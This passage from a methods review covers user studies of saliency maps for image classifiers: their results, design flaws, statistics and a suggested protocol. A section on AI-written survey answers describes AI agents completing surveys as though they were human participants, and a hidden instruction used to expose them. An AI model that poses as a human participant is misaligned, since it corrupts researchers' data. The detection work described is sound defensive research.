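None of the maps significantly improved people's accuracy. On the dog pictures, the Extremal Perturbation maps and the similar photographs made people significantly less accurate. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group that judged dogs. On the altered dog pictures, people accepted wrong labels more often with any of the visual aids than with the confidence score alone. The maps usually highlighted a broad area of the dog's body, so a viewer who doesn't know the breeds has little reason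 to reject the label.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people were more accurate when the map matched the object's location. For 150 correctly labelled photographs from each collection, they compared three localisation scores with people's accuracy on the same photographs. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. People often accepted the right label even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could see it themselves.

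These correlations are evidence against using localisation scores as a substitute for user studies, but they probably understate the true relationship. The 161 participants each judged 30 ImageNet photographs, but these judgements were spread over 450 photographs and five conditions, so only about two people saw each photograph in each condition. A photograph's accuracy was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and this noise weakens any correlation.

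*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether explanations of wrong answers mislead people. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers designed to be interpretable, in studies with nearly 1,000 participants in total. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and produces heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a picture to patches from training photographs.

In the agreement task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. That is plausible, but the 60% figure alone can't show that explanations increased trust, because it isn't compared with ratings of the same predictions shown without explanations. The experiment with altered dog pictures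 is better evidence because its comparison group saw everything except the explanation.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer by recognising the object. Accuracy was about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Guessing is a fair baseline because a person without names or explanations could only guess. But it is also a very low baseline, and real users would normally see the names.

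Other researchers have started to reuse these tasks. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a pilot in which 33 people judged bird classifications using explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM. Each person did three trials per method in each task, so each method's score on a task comes from 99 answers. The margin of error for a score near 50% is about 10 points, so the pilot can reveal large differences between methods but not small ones. Because every trial included an explanation, the agreement task again can't show whether explanations raised trust.

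### Choosing between models

Developers might use saliency maps to choose between classifiers or anticipate their failures. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested both uses with people who had experience in machine learning. In the model selection task, participants compared a network that detected buses and trains with one that had learned from wrong labels and responded to cars, vans and trucks instead. They chose which network they thought was more likely to classify each picture correctly and which one a company should deploy. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's output.

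Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps, "oracle" maps or no maps. The researchers drew the artificial oracle maps by simple rules so that most test pictures with the same answer had the same pattern of highlights. Some groups saw maps only with the practice examples, and others saw them during the test too.

| | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
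| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Im and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups with and without maps. Judging by the percentages, each group had about six people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of ten points. The oracle result is still informative because people who had worked out the pattern should have scored close to 100%, and even those who saw the maps did not. Participants interpreted the highlights in many different ways.

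The claim in the paper's summary that explanations also helped people describe the networks more accurately holds only for the oracle maps, and only in one task. When choosing between networks, 42% of participants with oracle maps mentioned false alarms on cars, compared with 17% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. In the blur task, most pictures without a detected vehicle stayed that way after blurring. Of the people without maps, 83% mentioned this simple pattern, compared with only 12.5% of those with real maps. People who saw a map for every picture tended to interpret each one separately, which may be why they missed the pattern.

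### Adding words to the map

Adding a word to a saliency map might help if maps fail because they show where the relevant part of a picture is but not what matters about it. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on models that judge how well two pictures match, rather than on classifiers. For a ring and a necklace, a map might correctly highlight the whole necklace without showing why the two match, whereas the word "golden" gives the reason. The system picks an attribute partly by how well its location in the picture fits the saliency map.

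Fifty-nine people saw a picture and two candidates, and guessed which candidate the model considered the better match.

| What people saw | Fashion | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Attribute words | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Saliency maps and words | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| Random maps and words | 65.8% | 59.2% |

The paper's reported gain of 3 to 7.5 points is for words alone, compared with the pictures or the maps, whichever did better. Adding words to maps raised accuracy by 13.3 points for fashion but lowered it by 1.3 points for animals. For animals, people did better with words and random maps than with words and real maps. Each person answered ten questions, so each figure in the table is based on about 42 answers and has a margin of error of around 15 points. The words look promising, but the study can't show whether maps add anything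 to them. All the participants who saw only maps for the fashion pictures called them helpful, although they did worse than people who had no maps.

### Why the results disagree

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a condition without explanations, 26 reported a benefit, 33 reported no effect and 14 reported harm. The numbers add up to more than 47 because many studies found different effects in different conditions. These counts are only a rough guide, since the review didn't exclude studies with weak methods and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis.

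Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or bug. For example, participants who had seen a classifier's maps were less willing to recommend it for sale if it was biased and more willing if it was sound. Maps also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished similar leaves, but not why it confused similar classes. They rarely helped people who had to classify everyday objects, bird species or medical scans themselves.

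Task difficulty explains some of this. People can check a label like "lorikeet" by looking at the bird, so a map adds little. When they can't tell one breed of dog from another, they can't judge whether the highlighted fur supports the label, and they tend to accept the label. The leaves were difficult too, but participants had time to learn from examples, and the useful details were visible once participants knew where to look. Müller found the same in studies of teaching, where people who had seen maps while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test.

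Whether the decisive cue has a definite location seems to matter more than difficulty. A map can usefully show the location of snow, but not of the exact shape of a fox's ear, the overall contrast of a picture or a wrong label in the training data. Müller concludes that maps help when knowing which part of an image the classifier relies on is enough to work out which cue it uses. Some of her evidence comes from Colin and colleagues, but she also cites a 2020 experiment by Shen and Huang, in which maps made people worse at identifying the classifier's wrong label when it had confused things that look alike. Maps also made people worse at this when the mistake came from background features, so a definite location does not guarantee that a map will help.

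An experiment with an artificial task gives a more direct test. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves with random ups and downs, plus one added peak or valley that determined the output of a simulated classifier. A heatmap marked where this feature was, but people had to look at the curve to see whether it was a peak or a valley. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the output for 20 more, with the heatmap still visible.

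| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People who saw heatmaps that were 70% right scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they learned almost nothing from them. The difference between heatmaps that were 85% and 100% right was inconclusive. Faithfulness clearly mattered in this experiment, although deletion scores didn't predict usefulness in the study by Colin and colleagues. A likely reason is that people can often recognise the object in a photograph even when the heatmap is poor, whereas they couldn't rely on recognition with the curves used here. The deletion scores of saliency methods may also differ too little to affect people, or may measure faithfulness badly.

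Even with a perfectly placed heatmap, some participants predicted the classifier's output very well while others stayed near 50% accuracy. Some of those who predicted well still described the wrong rule. Forward simulation and naming the rule therefore measure different abilities, even for a cue as simple as a peak.

The size of the benefit from explanations depends on what they are compared with. Müller notes that studies comparing performance with random guessing tended to find a benefit, but none of them found it in every condition. Comparing with a group that sees the classifier's confidence is a stricter test. Comparing with maps that don't depend on the classifier tests whether people benefit from the explanation or just from highlighting.

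The ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can change the conclusion. After they reweighted their results for unaltered photographs to match the normal mix of easy and hard ones, a rule that accepted every label above a set confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score beat this rule by 4 points, and people who saw heatmaps beat it by 6 to 8. Comparing the heatmap groups only with the rule would therefore make saliency maps look more helpful than they were. The maps shown to one of those groups only marked the main object and contained no information about the classifier.

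## Faults in the design of user studies and how to limit them

Most papers on explanation methods do not test them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation in the title or abstract, and only 128 (0.7% of the total) had run one.

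The true share is probably much higher, because this search missed user studies that the abstract didn't mention. Müller noticed while collecting studies of saliency maps that abstracts often leave them out. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta and colleagues (2022) read the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included a user study and 33% offered only a few example explanations as evidence.

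More user studies wouldn't necessarily help. *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues, 2022) argues that running no user study is better than running a careless one. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part.

### An unclear question

The question "Does this map explain the prediction?" can mean several things. Elisha and colleagues sort such questions by whether they concern one class or a comparison between classes, and by whether the class is narrow, like "sports car", or broad, like "car". For one photograph, they drew separate maps for "why a sports car?", "why a sports car and not a convertible?" and "why a sports car and not another kind of car?"

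They also propose a different version of the deletion test for each kind of question. The test tracks the gap between the two classes' scores for the comparison with a convertible, and the average fall in the scores of all the car classes for "why a car?". A map of the whole vehicle might do well on the second test and badly on the first. If participants interpret the question differently, they will disagree about such a map even though they all understand it.

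Elisha and colleagues didn't try their questions on people, so the size of this problem is uncertain. Researchers could measure it by giving each wording to a random half of the participants and checking whether the ranking of the methods changes.

Some questions all but give away the expected answer. Suh and colleagues found many studies that simply asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it to an obviously bad one with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

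The answer format can also hide a real difference. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) points out that true-or-false and multiple-choice questions reward lucky guesses and ignore people's second choices. Its participants selected squares on a grid instead. They also judged the maps' helpfulness before and after seeing the sharp version of a blurred photograph. The order matters because a map seems more informative once people know what the picture shows.

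### Hand-picked pictures

A later version, *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022), describes a method for repairing saliency maps distorted by blur. The paper openly states that the researchers picked ten photographs partly because the repaired maps fell between the distorted and undistorted ones, as they had in simulations. This is a reasonable way to test whether people notice the difference, but it can't show how often the repair would help with ordinary photographs, because the researchers excluded photographs without the expected pattern.

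Hand-picking which parts of a network to test may not always matter much. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly activate one part of a network, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. Participants did slightly better on parts that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random parts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate advantage.

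It is safest to draw pictures at random and report any restrictions on the selection. Alqaraawi and colleagues drew only from photographs that the network hadn't trained on and that had middling class scores. In pilot studies, people could almost never predict the network's output for low-scoring photographs and could easily predict it for high-scoring ones. The restriction made the experiment more sensitive, but the results apply only to photographs with middling scores.

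Studies of individual neurons often have a less obvious selection problem, because participants see only the photographs that activate the neuron most. If a neuron responds only to huskies, the description "dog" fits all its top photographs, even though most photographs of dogs don't activate it. Visual summaries have a similar problem, since a summary of bird heads contains no photographs in which the classifier ignored the head.

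*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a description matches a neuron's activity across all photographs. Raters see more of the photographs likely to affect the result, and those photographs then get less weight in the calculation to correct for the uneven sampling. This method reached the same accuracy as purely random sampling with about one-thirtieth of the ratings.

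### Participants who want to please

Participants tend to give the answers they think the researchers want, which Bylinskii and colleagues call the "good subject effect". The researchers' friends and coworkers are especially likely to do this, and Suh and colleagues found that many papers don't disclose such connections. In the 2025 test of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini as raters of saliency maps, the researchers provided the human ratings themselves.

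To limit bias, researchers usually recruit strangers, give the methods neutral names and shuffle their positions. If the new method is always on the right, participants may work out which one it is, or click on the right out of habit. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers choosing the pictures most similar to a reference picture favoured those closer to it on the page. The project placed pictures at random, so this bias mostly added noise instead of favouring particular pictures.

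### Careless answers

Participants give many wrong answers even to easy questions. Oikarinen and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, to mark photographs that contained something unambiguous, such as a lizard. The workers were wrong 13% of the time.

This error rate is a serious problem for anything rare. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, one worker will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues combine several workers' answers with Bayes' rule. If $a$ out of $m$ workers say that a lizard is present, the probability that they are right is

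$$P = \frac{(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}\,\beta + \eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}(1-\beta)}$$

where $\eta$ is the error rate and $\beta$ is the share of photographs with a lizard. With $\eta = 0.13$ and $\beta = 0.01$, two workers who both say yes are right only 31% of the time, and three are right 75% of the time. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so it can't correct for a picture that misleads everyone.

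Replacing the fixed $\beta$ with a prediction for each photograph from the vision-language model SigLIP reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. But SigLIP had also helped produce the descriptions that did best in the comparison. Those descriptions still did best with a fixed $\beta$, but by a smaller margin, so researchers should avoid using the same model to produce descriptions and evaluate them.

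Easy questions can also identify careless participants. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who passed a test on four unambiguous saliency maps. The Hubble project sometimes included a copy of the reference picture among the options, so that one answer was clearly correct.

### Answers written by AI

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky et al., 2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarise a text. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-generated ones. Six of the 44 had kept these answers and treated them like any others.

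The share of participants who appear to use AI depends heavily on where they are recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) flagged participants who admitted using AI or showed suspicious copying and pasting. In mid-2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment service popular with academics, and 83.7% on MTurk.

Far fewer survey responses seem to come from AI agents working without a person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and hasn't let outsiders examine the detection tool. The flagged responses were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

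AI-written answers are a particular danger for studies of semantic clarity because they resemble each other. Xu and Malkin found an average similarity of 0.535 between suspected AI answers and 0.347 between the others, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Suppose 20 of 50 participants paste the same word from a chatbot. They form 190 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so about 16% of all pairs will match perfectly even if no other answers do, which will make the region seem clearer than it is.

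No simple remedy for participants' use of AI is enough. Xu and Malkin flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific as suspected AI users, and none of 50 when they asked people not to use AI, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people afterwards is also unreliable, since everyone on Prolific denied using AI, including those who had been flagged. Excluding people who finish quickly doesn't work reliably either, because suspected AI users were, if anything, slower.

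Combining several checks for AI agents works better than relying on one. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. An instruction hidden from human readers exposed five of the agents every time but never caught the other four. Two of those four always failed reCAPTCHA, an automated test for bots, and the other two always tried to paste text. Together, the hidden instruction, reCAPTCHA and a check for pasting would have caught every run, though they might also have flagged some real people.

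The agents differed from people most in their written answers. A saliency study that collects only clicks misses this evidence, so it should include at least one open question. However, Rilla and colleagues compared the average answers of agents and people, so their results don't show how reliably anyone could identify a single agent. They also ran the agents in early 2026, and newer ones may write more like people.

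### Learning from one condition to the next

When the same person sees several kinds of map, the first can affect answers about the second. Suppose 40% of people notice without maps that a classifier relies on snow, and 80% notice with them. A researcher tests everyone both ways, showing half of them the maps first. Those people still know about the snow when the maps are removed, so 80% of them report it in both conditions. The average without maps is then 60%, so the maps seem to add 20 points instead of 40. Varying the order doesn't fix this, because learning carries over only from the maps to the condition without them.

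Tasks with a rule to discover therefore need separate groups. Separate groups can also be useful for ratings. Zhao and colleagues showed each person only one type of display, so that people wouldn't judge heatmaps by comparison with contours. But differences between people add noise, so studies with separate groups need more participants. If people do see several conditions, researchers can analyse only the first condition each person saw, as a check.

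### Missing controls

Nearly a third of the studies that Müller reviewed did not compare explanations with a condition without them, and even that comparison may not be enough. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people were right only about half the time without example images, which is no better than guessing, and 82% of the time with artificial images generated by a popular explanation method. But they were right 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part of the network.

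For saliency maps, different controls rule out different explanations of a good result.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| No map | People can do the task from the photograph alone |
| Random region of the object, equal in size | Any piece of the object would do |
| Map from another photograph of the class | People respond to the usual position or style of the highlight |
| Map from a network with randomised weights | People respond to outlines that don't depend on what the network learned |

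The control maps should be similar in visual style to the real ones. If the randomised network's maps are speckled and the trained network's are smooth, people may prefer the smooth ones because they look nicer. Nauta and colleagues also recommend randomising the network several times, since a single random version might produce a map like the trained network's by chance.

### Why 120 ratings may be worth 32

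Suppose twelve people each rate ten maps from 1 to 5. This gives 120 ratings, but they aren't independent, because a generous person tends to be generous every time. If the correlation between ratings by the same person is $\rho = 0.3$, then with $m = 10$ ratings each, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

The average of the 120 ratings is only as precise as an average of 120/3.7, or about 32, independent ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error is about 0.34 points, instead of the 0.18 it would be if all 120 were independent.

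This is still too optimistic if the researchers want to draw conclusions about maps in general, because all twelve people rated the same ten. A model with effects for both raters and maps accounts for this:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of map $j$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is the person's generosity, $s_j$ is how good people generally find the map, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. Suppose these three sources account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variation. With a total variance of 1, the variance of the average is

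$$\frac{0.3}{12} + \frac{0.2}{10} + \frac{0.5}{120} \approx 0.049$$

which is equivalent to about 20 independent ratings. With only ten maps, the equivalent number can't rise above 50 however many people take part, because the middle term doesn't shrink. If 40 people rate the same ten maps, their 400 ratings are worth about 35 independent ones. If each person instead rates ten maps from a pool of 100, the same number of ratings is worth about 93.

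When everyone rates two methods on the same photographs, a person's generosity raises both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. But some people like one method's style more than others do, and some photographs suit one method better. The statistical model should therefore let the difference between the methods vary by person and by photograph. Otherwise, a preference that comes from a few people or photographs may appear to be general.

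Studies should report agreement between raters beside the average rating. If six people rate a map 1 and six rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all twelve had rated it 3. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, but works for any number of raters. Agreement can vary a lot between questions about the same material. When Xu and Malkin had two researchers judge whether answers were AI-written, alpha was 0.718. For how detailed the answers were, which should have been more objective, it was only 0.470.

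### Planted cues

Researchers can test whether people rate faithful maps more highly, which these precautions do not show, by training a classifier on pictures with a planted cue, such as a red dot on every cat. They then know which region a map should highlight. About a quarter of the studies Müller reviewed manipulated the model or its data in a similar way.

The researchers first have to confirm that the classifier uses the cue. Nauta and colleagues suggest checking that its accuracy is almost perfect, but high accuracy is weak evidence when the classifier could also tell the classes apart without the cue, as with cats and dogs. A better test is to put the dot on images of dogs and see whether the output changes to "cat".

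Participants can then compare a map that highlights the dot with a false one that highlights the cat's face. They also need to see examples of the classifier's outputs, including some for dogs with dots. Without these, they can't know that the classifier relies on the dot, and choosing the face would be sensible. If they still prefer the face after seeing the examples, they are judging the map by its plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

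Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use a method that doesn't require a new classifier. They arrange four photographs in a square, two from the class in question and two from other classes. For example, a map for "tabby" should highlight the cats and not the sports cars. Their main score is the share of positive importance that falls on the photographs of the class in question. The method assumes that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class, which is doubtful for one of their pairs, the Bernese mountain dog and the Greater Swiss mountain dog. The method also can't show whether a map highlights the right part of the cat.

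A planted cue is usually small, visible and easy to name, so people who choose the right map when the cue is a red dot might not do so when it is subtler. Finding one planted cue may also make them suspicious of every later picture, so this test should come last or use separate participants.

### A short protocol

A study of how clear and plausible two saliency methods are could follow these steps. The numbers are starting points to adjust after a pilot study.

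1. Before collecting data, publish the question, the main measure and the rules for excluding participants. Show participants the whole question, such as "Which part of the picture made the classifier choose husky over malamute?"
2. Draw 100 photographs at random from those the classifier didn't train on. Make four maps for each, one from each method, one of a random region of the object and one from a randomised network. Give all four the same highlighted area and colours.
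3. Try the study on about ten people to find unclear instructions and estimate how much ratings vary between people and between photographs.
4. Recruit 60 people with no connection to the researchers, and avoid MTurk. Ask them not to use AI, and record pasting with their consent.
5. Begin with four easy maps as an entry test, and hide two more questions with certain answers among the rest.
6. Show each person 20 photographs in random order, five with each kind of map, and never repeat a photograph. Each map then gets three ratings.
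7. Ask for a name for the highlighted region before revealing the classifier's output, and for a rating afterwards.
8. Finish with a planted cue, and use new participants for any task in which people have to discover a rule.
9. Analyse the ratings with effects for people and photographs. Report the difference between the methods with its margin of error, the agreement for each kind of map, and the results with and without the excluded participants.
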